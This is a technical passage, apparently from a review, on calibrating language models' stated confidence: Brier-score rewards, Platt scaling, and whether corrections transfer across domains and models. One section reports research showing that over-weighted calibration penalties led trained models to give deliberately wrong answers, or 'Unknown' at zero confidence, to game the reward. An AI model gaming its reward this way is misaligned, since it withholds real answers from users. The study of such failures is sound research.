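The ordinary model's stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right, so no correction that rises with stated confidence could have made it useful. But stating 63% after every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.233, which accounts for about 85% of the improvement. The rest comes from better ranking, and the second network also provides most of that gain. On mathematics problems, the second network did slightly better than RLCR, with a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.17.

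Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same reward by starting from abstention. They first tried stating an error penalty in the prompt and varying it during training. This failed, much as stated penalties had failed to influence models in tests of abstention. The model's refusals hardly depended on the penalty, and it refused too often even when the penalty was zero.

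So they had the model state a confidence *p* instead and worked out what it would have earned at every threshold *t*, if it had answered whenever *p* was at least *t*. They rescaled the points so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and declining 2*t* − 1, which leaves the break-even probability at *t*. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\text{right: } \int_0^p 1\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2p-p^2, \qquad \text{wrong: } \int_0^p (-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -p^2$$

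Both results equal *y* − (*p* − *y*)², the RLCR reward. Training a model with RLCR in effect trains it on the abstention game at every penalty at once.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The model got 36.1% right with a Brier score of 0.518 (lower is better) when trained with the ordinary reward, and 39.5% right with a score of 0.161 when trained with the averaged reward. Always stating 39.5% would have scored 0.239, so here the model also became much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The critic, a network that PPO already trains to predict the reward, scored even better, at 0.141. Developers who keep that network may not need the model to state a number.

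Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a reward combining correctness with a Brier penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers if the penalty has too much weight. If the penalty counts twice as much as correctness, an honest attempt with probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of at most 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is between 0 and 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero, so on hard questions it has a higher expected reward. Among rewards that make honest confidence optimal, those that avoid this problem never give a lower reward for a right answer than for a wrong answer with the same confidence.

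This happened in training. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty instead of Brier | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

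Some of the models trained this way answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, but the double penalty did almost no harm on one of two mathematics datasets. Even a reward that passed the test lowered accuracy on easy problems in the other dataset from 53% to 33%.

Tan and colleagues also compared safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more or less heavily than underconfidence. The trained models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalized less. Developers can therefore choose which error they prefer, though a model trained to lean one way needs its own correction.

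*ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score without reinforcement learning. It fine-tunes the model on the squared error of every confidence level the model might write, weighted by the probability of writing that level. The model minimizes this loss by always writing the available confidence level closest to its true chance of being right. If training succeeded completely, it would also remove the random variation that makes single reports hard to correct.

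All these methods need known outcomes, and all except the second network require changing the model. A user of a commercial model usually has to correct its stated probabilities without changing the model itself.

### How many outcomes it takes to win

Return to the model that states 95%, is right 82% of the time and gets a behavioral correction to 90%. Someone with *n* known outcomes could instead replace 95% with the share that came true. This estimate is right on average, but chance adds 0.82 × 0.18/*n* to its expected Brier score. The behavioral correction adds 0.08², however many outcomes there are. The outcomes therefore win when

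$$n \;>\; \frac{0.82\times 0.18}{0.08^2} \approx 23$$

The number depends heavily on how large an error the behavioral correction leaves.

| Error left | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points | 8 points | 13 points (no correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes needed to beat it | 1,476 | 369 | 92 | 23 | 9 |

These outcomes must all come from statements to which the model gave 95%. Platt scaling can pool outcomes across all stated probabilities, but it estimates two numbers instead of one, which roughly doubles the loss due to chance. If the error were 8 points at every stated probability, Platt scaling would need about 46 outcomes in total.

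Experiments gave similar numbers. *BAS* (2026) found that isotonic regression performed close to its best with 50 to 100 known outcomes and much worse with 25 or fewer. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) got large improvements from 50 examples on mathematics questions, using confidence computed from the model's output probabilities. Harder datasets needed fewer examples because a random sample contained more errors to learn from. In their work on Laya, Khan and Misri needed about 10 labeled items per group for temperature scaling, 20 for Platt scaling and 80 for isotonic regression. Platt scaling did best with 320 per group.

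So a few dozen outcomes are more useful than any number of bets if a model's beliefs are far off, but the bets may be as useful as hundreds of outcomes if the beliefs are nearly right and only the reports are distorted.

Researchers can also combine the two. In this example, the best weighted average of the observed share and the behavioral correction gives the share a weight of *n*/(*n* + 23), so the correction counts as much as 23 outcomes. With 23 real outcomes, the combination has half the expected excess error of either one alone. But the 23 comes from the 8-point error, which researchers wouldn't know in advance and would have to guess from earlier questions or other models.

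### A fair test

For a fair test, researchers would fix everything about the profile before any outcome is known. They would write down the prompts, the stakes, the margin, the slope, the intercept, and a rule for leaving a model's stated probabilities alone if its choices don't respond to the price. That rule matters because in the RiskEval experiments the models' stated confidence was a better guide than their choices. The test would exclude the questions used for the bets and cover only events that happened after the models finished training.

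The behavioral correction would then compete on the same questions with

- the stated probabilities as they are
- the average of several repeated reports
- one behavioral line shared by all models
- Platt scaling fitted to 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 known outcomes
- a weighted combination of the bets and those outcomes.

Repeated reports belong on the list because they need no outcomes either. In the experiments with the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, averaging ten forecasts from Qwen3 32B lowered its Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143, about as much as Platt scaling did. The shared line also belongs on the list because individual measurements didn't beat the population average in the Amsterdam experiment on loss aversion.

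The main result would be the difference in Brier score between the behavioral correction and Platt scaling on later outcomes. Researchers would fit Platt scaling to many random sets of outcomes at each size, because one lucky set of 25 could decide the comparison. The profile is worth as many outcomes as Platt scaling needs to bring its average score below the behavioral correction's.

Such a test needs many questions. Correcting a 95% to 90% raises the squared error by 0.0075 if the event happens and lowers it by 0.0925 if it doesn't. If 82% of the events happen, the average gain is 0.0105, and about 105 questions give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. If 90% happen, the correction is exactly right, but the average gain is only 0.0025 and the test needs about 1,100 questions. The benefit is therefore hardest to detect in the models the method suits best, those with sound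 beliefs and distorted reports. Including more extreme probabilities won't necessarily help, because although the correction changes their odds most, their errors are rare.

Researchers should also report results separately for future events and for the model's own answers. An average over both could hide that a correction helps with one and hurts with the other.

No study appears to have run this test on a language model. Smolin and Wilder came closest, collecting reports, bets and known outcomes for the same 1,500 cases. But they used the inferred beliefs to predict the models' choices and didn't score them as corrected probabilities. Their method also uses the reports to set the scale of belief, so a new analysis would first need bets on known odds from the same models. Todasco had bets and outcomes but didn't ask for probabilities, so there are none to correct.

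## Whether a correction carries over to other domains and models

Suppose researchers find that a model is right 75% of the time when it states 90%, so they replace every 90% with 75%. They then apply the correction to another subject, where the model's 90% answers are right 93% of the time. The correction worsens the expected Brier score of those answers from 0.066 to 0.098.

Write *s* for the stated probability, *c* for the corrected one and *f* for the true frequency. The correction changes the expected Brier score by

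$$(c-f)^2-(s-f)^2 \;=\; (s-c)(2f-s-c)$$

Lowering 90% to 75% helps when the true frequency is below their midpoint, 82.5%, and hurts when it is above. A correction borrowed from another domain or model helps if it is in the right direction and less than twice as large as the correction the new questions need.

| True frequency behind a stated 90% | Left at 90% | Corrected to 75% | Corrected halfway, to 82.5% |
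|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.210 | 0.188 | 0.193 |
| 82.5% | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.144 |
| 93% | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.076 |

Applying half of the correction gives three quarters of the benefit in the top row and causes a third of the harm in the bottom row. Anyone unsure whether a correction applies to new questions should probably use only part of it.

So far, researchers seem to have transferred only corrections and predictors that learned from known outcomes to new domains or models. Such a correction also adjusts for errors in a model's beliefs, which can be larger in one subject than in another. A correction based on bets might transfer better, because it only needs the model to turn beliefs into numbers in the same way. The closest evidence is that Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' choices in a domain they had left out of the fitting. The margin would also have to carry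 over, but models' caution changes with the stakes and with who gets the money.

### The same model on harder questions

A correction can fail on new questions even if the model reports in the same way. One example is the earlier imaginary model before training, whose beliefs are sound. It believes 60% on hard questions and 90% on easy ones, but 20% of the time it writes the wrong one of these two numbers. How often it is right when it writes 90% therefore depends on how many of the questions are hard.

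| Share of hard questions | How often the model writes 90% | How often a stated 90% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 80% | 32% | 75% |

Researchers could use the middle column to fix this. If a fraction *h* of the questions is hard, this model writes 90% on a fraction 0.8 − 0.6*h* of them. If it writes 90% on 32% of a new set, *h* must be 80%, and researchers can replace its 90% with 75% without knowing any outcomes. This assumes that the model still has the same two beliefs and mixes up the numbers as often as before. Real models have many more than two levels of belief, so the estimate would be much rougher.

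Whether a correction carries over can depend more on the difficulty of the problems than on their subject. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for its confidence on several sets of mathematics problems. On a set of mixed difficulty, its confidence averaged 99.5% and it was right 79.8% of the time. On problems from a hard 2025 competition, its confidence averaged 97.7% and it was right 18.7% of the time. A correction fitted on the mixed set that lowered the model's usual stated confidence to 80% would still have left it about 61 points too confident on the competition problems.

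### A fixed multiplier for forecasts

Alur and colleagues compared corrections fitted on one forecasting benchmark with corrections taken from elsewhere. They applied them to the AIA Forecaster's predictions on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark, averaging ten forecasts for each question. To fit a correction on ForecastBench itself, they left out each question in turn and used the others. They also fitted corrections on an older benchmark by Halawi and others, and tried one multiplier that needed no fitting, the square root of 3 (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed for combining forecasts. Without any correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

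| Correction | Fixed multiplier of 1.73 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Ordinary least squares | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling kept about half of its benefit when it came from the other benchmark. Isotonic regression kept only about a seventh, probably because its many steps follow the details of the questions used to fit them. The fixed multiplier gave 93% of the benefit of the Platt scaling fitted on the spot. (Some of these gaps are only a few thousandths, so chance may account for part of them.)

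A multiplier of 1.73 is a strong correction. It turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81%, 80% into 92% and 90% into 98%. By the midpoint rule, moving 80% to 92% helps only if events stated at 80% happen more than about 86% of the time, and moving 90% to 98% helps only if events stated at 90% happen more than about 94% of the time.

A year later, Yuan and colleagues applied the same multiplier to GPT-5.1's forecasts on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They didn't report whether chance could explain this change, but the multiplier clearly didn't produce an improvement like the one in the AIA Forecaster.

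The most likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues corrected single forecasts, whereas Alur and colleagues corrected averages of ten. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model's forecast is 55% in half of its runs and 85% in the rest. The average forecast of 70% is too low, and the multiplier raises it to almost exactly 80%. But the multiplier also raises a single forecast of 85% to 95%, which is too high.

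| Forecast | Expected Brier score before | After multiplying the log-odds by 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of many runs (70%) | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| Single run (55% or 85%) | 0.193 | 0.195 |

GPT-5.1's single forecasts were also noisier than the AIA Forecaster's. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140 for the AIA Forecaster and from 0.1517 to 0.1417 for GPT-5.1. Averaging lowers the expected Brier score by the amount of variance it removes, so these improvements correspond to a typical scatter among runs of about 7 percentage points for the AIA Forecaster and 10.5 for GPT-5.1.

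Yuan and colleagues measured noise a second way by asking GPT-5.1 for the probability that each event would not happen. This forecast and the original one should add up to 100%. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared deviation from 100% by 76%. The reduction would have been 90% if the deviation were all independent noise, so most of the inconsistency was noise. The multiplier increased the squared deviation by 61%.

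Differences in the questions could also explain part of the difference in results. ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with questions built from datasets, such as whether a share price will be higher on a later date. The two studies used questions released about two years apart, and Yuan and colleagues gave the market and dataset groups equal weight. When the true chance is close to 50%, a multiplier above 1 can only make forecasts worse. If a model states 60% when the true chance is 50%, the multiplier raises the expected Brier score from 0.260 to 0.278.

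The prompts were another possible cause. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that it was a well-calibrated forecaster and that scoring would penalize overconfidence. This instruction may have changed how confident the model's stated probabilities were, but they didn't test this.

Applying the multiplier to GPT-5.1's ten-run averages would help decide between these explanations. If the Brier score improves, noise in the single forecasts was the main problem. If it still gets worse, the cause is more likely the questions, the prompt or the model.

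### A separate offset for each source

If different kinds of questions need different corrections, researchers can fit a correction with a part that varies. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, did this for a system that searches the web and updates a written summary of the evidence as it goes. Its test questions came from nine sources, and the correction was

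$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} \;=\; a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b + \delta_s$$

where *p* is the forecast, *q* the corrected forecast and δ*ₛ* an offset for source *s*. All sources share the slope *a* and the intercept *b*. The fitting also adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared offsets, which keeps an offset near zero unless the outcomes give good reason to move it. A source with few outcomes therefore gets nearly the same correction as the others.

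Murphy introduced the offsets because the system tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of public statistics. But in the main setup, the language model never saw the DBnomics questions, and a separate calculation based on similar past data produced those probabilities. The difference is a good reason to correct the sources separately, but weak evidence that a language model's reporting changes from one source to another.

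An offset also can't fix every kind of overconfidence, because it moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, either toward yes or toward no. If a source's 90% forecasts are too high and its 10% forecasts are too low, it needs its own slope.

Even questions from a single source can differ too much to share one correction. Among the Wikipedia questions, those about swimming records came out yes 99% of the time, and those about a chess player's rating rising by at least 1% came out yes 1% of the time. If forecasts were too cautious on both, the first would need to be raised and the second lowered, which a shared offset can't do.

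The benefit was small. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no statistically clear overall improvement from calibration. Preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5 were more encouraging. The table shows the improvement in the Brier Index, which is 100 times one minus the square root of the Brier score. (At an index of 70, gaining one point means lowering the Brier score from 0.090 to about 0.084.)

| Correction for Kimi K2.5 | Gain with crowd forecasts in the prompt | Gain without them |
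|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.72 | 1.48 |
| Platt scaling with source offsets | 0.98 | 1.80 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary Platt scaling, and the offsets added about 0.3 points. Both corrections helped roughly twice as much when the prompt left out the crowd's forecast. According to Murphy, this is because a crowd forecast gives the model a good starting point and leaves less to correct. A correction fitted without crowd forecasts may therefore be too strong for prompts that include them.

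Murphy's main calibration results may also look better than they would on new questions. To correct each forecast, Murphy fitted the line on all the other forecasts, which could include the same question with a different date. Leaving out all forecasts on the same question would be a better test, and leaving out all questions from the same source would best test whether a correction carries over.

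### Moving corrections between sets of questions

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested such transfers more directly in question answering. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, they fitted Platt scaling on one of three question sets and applied it to all three: MMLU (exam questions), SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Five open-weight models answered the questions, and one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, then rewrote all the answers so that their wording matched the corrected confidence.

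The models answered without stating probabilities. In one version of the experiment, three small language models read each answer and judged how confident it sounded. The table shows the results for this version, with the average reduction in calibration error after rewriting.

| Correction fitted on | Overconfidence there | Error reduction on SQuAD 2.0 | Error reduction on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
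| MMLU | 5 points | 21% | 12% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 29 points | 43% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | 36 points | 47% | 40% |

Every correction helped, as the midpoint rule predicts, because the models were overconfident on all three sets. The correction from MMLU was too weak for the other two. SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA needed corrections of similar size, so each one's correction worked well on the other. No set had underconfident answers, so the experiment couldn't produce a failure like the one at the start of this section.

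The models were more overconfident on some question sets than on others mainly because some sets were harder. Their accuracy was 72% on MMLU, 56% on SQuAD 2.0 and 49% on TruthfulQA, but their answers sounded about 78% confident on MMLU and 83% or 84% confident on the other two.

Yeh and colleagues also report that borrowed corrections sometimes beat those fitted on the same dataset, but I would not conclude this from their MMLU results. When they measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, the correction from TruthfulQA reduced the error on MMLU by 62%, compared with 50% for MMLU's own. However, the published percentages and absolute changes imply that the borrowed correction started from a larger error, about 0.33 compared with about 0.21. MMLU's own correction left less error, about 0.10 compared with about 0.125.

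Predictors with more parameters transfer worse. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) trained probes, simple statistical models that use a language model's internal activations before it answers to estimate the chance that its answer will be right. Some were trained directly on which answers were right, and others were trained to imitate a better probe that also had access to the finished answer. The table shows calibration error after 500 training examples, averaged over five open-weight models (in the last row, over all models and pairs of domains).

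| Tested on | Probe trained on right and wrong answers | Probe trained to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Another dataset in the same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Another domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The domains were factual recall, logic and mathematics. When probes trained in one domain were tested in another, their probabilities were less accurate than always stating 50%. Always stating 50% would have given an error of at most 0.15, because Kale had balanced the datasets so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65%. More training data didn't reliably help. The imitating probe's error in another domain was 0.60 with 25 training examples and only slightly lower with 500.

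A probe learns which patterns of activation go with correct answers, and those patterns may differ between recalling a fact and solving an equation. Platt scaling only stretches and shifts a number the model has already produced, so it can go wrong in far fewer ways. The probes' failure therefore casts more doubt on complicated corrections than on simple ones.

### Training that carries over in part

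Developers can instead train a model to state better probabilities and hope that the improvement extends to other subjects. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems and had them state their confidence twice. Before reasoning, a model estimated its chance of solving the problem, and its reward depended on how close the estimate was to its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimated the chance that its answer was right, and its reward depended on how well this estimate matched the actual result.

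The researchers then tested the second estimate on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table shows calibration error before and after the training.

| Questions | 7-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (as in training) | 0.208, 0.028 | 0.137, 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.419, 0.093 | 0.248, 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276, 0.082 | 0.298, 0.111 |
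| SimpleQA | 0.720, 0.296 | 0.887, 0.399 |

This is the most encouraging evidence that better calibration can carry over. The training removed more than half of the error on every test, including those on subjects that have little to do with mathematics. But much of the error remained on SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% of the answers right. The smaller model's average confidence there was still roughly 35%. Its Brier score was 0.163, while stating 5% every time would have given a better score of 0.048.

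Good calibration on the training subject didn't guarantee good calibration elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the two targets swapped, so that the estimate before reasoning had to predict a single answer and the estimate after it had to predict the average success rate. On mathematics, the two versions of the smaller model were almost equally well calibrated, with errors of 0.024 for the swapped version and 0.028 for the original. On SimpleQA, the swapped version's error was 0.529 and the original's was 0.296, a difference that testing only on mathematics would not have revealed.

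Ni and colleagues trained a small separate network, CoCal, to predict which of a language model's answers were right, rather than correcting the model's stated confidence. They trained it on internal activations saved while the model learned mathematics from right-or-wrong rewards. They report that CoCal's lead over competing methods grew when they moved from mathematics to factual questions, and that it also worked on versions of the model it had not been trained on. The growing lead shows only that the other methods lost more accuracy in the move, so CoCal's own predictions may also have become less accurate.

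CoCal seems to have transferred in the kind of case where Kale's probes failed. It used the complete answer, while Kale's probes used only the question, and it was trained on the answers to about 40,000 problems instead of a few hundred. Either difference could help explain the better result. Both methods need access to a model's activations, so users of most commercial models can't apply them.

### Whether a model has a profile of its own

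Correcting a model's overconfidence separately in each subject only makes sense if the pattern across subjects is stable. Researchers can check this by splitting the questions at random into two halves, calculating the model's profile across subjects from each half, and correlating the two profiles. In an atlas of 33 language models, the median correlation was only 0.16.

A profile based on all the questions is more reliable than one based on half of them. The standard formula for doubling the length of a test gives

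$$\frac{2\times 0.16}{1+0.16} \approx 0.28$$

For a typical model, only about 28% of the variation between domains would recur, on average, in a new set of questions of the same size. If such a model looks 10 points more overconfident in law than in its other subjects, the best guess for the real difference is about 3 points. By the same formula, researchers would need roughly ten times as many questions to reach a reliability of 0.8.

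A study of individuated metacognition, meaning self-knowledge specific to one model, found that one model's confidence predicts another model's success about as well as its own. A simple explanation is that the same questions are hard for different models. If so, a stated probability would mostly measure how hard a question appears to be for models in general, and much less the particular model's own knowledge.

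Even so, two models can need very different corrections. Suppose two models are both right on 70% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The first states 90% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones, and the second states 70% and 60%. The two sets of probabilities separate easy questions from hard ones equally well, so each set predicts the other model's successes as well as its own model's. But the first model's probabilities are 20 points too high, while the second's need no correction.

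Kale's measurements of stated confidence suggest that models share a pattern but also differ from one another. The table shows the calibration error of seven models that stated their confidence after answering.

| Model | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
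| Qwen3 7B | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Logic had the largest error for five of the seven models, but GPT-5.4's largest error was in mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error in mathematics was about a third of GPT-5.4's, and nearly as low as its own error in factual recall. The two models' errors in mathematics differed by 0.21, while each varied by about 0.05 between random splits of the data.

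The sizes of these errors depend partly on how Kale balanced the datasets. If a model is right on 90% of a set and states 90% confidence on every question, removing questions it got right until its accuracy falls to 65% makes it look 25 points overconfident. The errors are therefore a poor guide to how much to correct each model on ordinary questions.

A sensible correction would estimate each model's overall level separately, but estimate the differences between subjects mostly from all models together. Researchers could then add a penalty like the one on Murphy's offsets, so that a model's correction in a subject departs from the shared pattern only as far as that model's own data support. Otherwise, individual corrections may do no better than a shared one, as in the Amsterdam experiment on loss aversion.

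### Before reusing a correction

The direction of the error matters most, and a few outcomes can often reveal a serious mistake. The earlier correction from 90% to 75% helps only if the true frequency is below 82.5%. Researchers could collect outcomes for 20 new statements at 90% and keep the correction only if at most 16 turned out true. If the true frequency were 93%, they would wrongly keep it about 5% of the time. If it were 75%, they would wrongly discard it about 23% of the time, and so miss an improvement without making the probabilities worse.

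When no outcomes are available, researchers can at least check the behavior the correction is based on. In the earlier worked example, when the model stated 90%, it accepted bets up to a break-even probability of 80%. Researchers could offer it a few bets on the new questions to see whether it still stops at 80%, and repeat the lotteries in case its caution has changed. If the switch point and the margin are both the same, the correction still recovers the model's beliefs, though those beliefs may be less accurate than before.

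Researchers can compare the difficulty of the old and new questions by checking how often the model states each probability on each set. A large change suggests a different mix of easy and hard questions, but similar frequencies don't prove that the mix is the same. Qwen3-8B, for example, stated nearly 100% on both easy and hard mathematics. If one model's confidence predicts another's success, researchers could use a well-calibrated model to estimate how hard the new questions are for an overconfident one.

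Researchers should also check where the questions come from, because prediction markets, economic statistics and exams differ in how often the answer is yes and how much anyone can know in advance. If a source was missing from the original data, its questions should get the shared correction, or only part of it, until some of their outcomes are known.

A correction fitted on averages of ten runs may also be wrong for single runs, and one fitted without crowd forecasts in the prompt may be wrong when the prompt includes them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence even depends on whether the answer appears in the user's message or the model's own. It is safest to fit the correction with the exact prompt and number of runs that users will have.

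A new version of a model needs to be measured again, on more than one subject. Finlay and colleagues trained a copy of their smaller model on mathematics, rewarding only right answers. Its calibration error hardly changed on mathematics (from 0.208 to 0.211) but rose from 0.419 to 0.609 on GPQA, although its accuracy on GPQA improved slightly, from 35.7% to 38.6%. Anyone who rechecked the old correction only on mathematics would have missed the change on GPQA.
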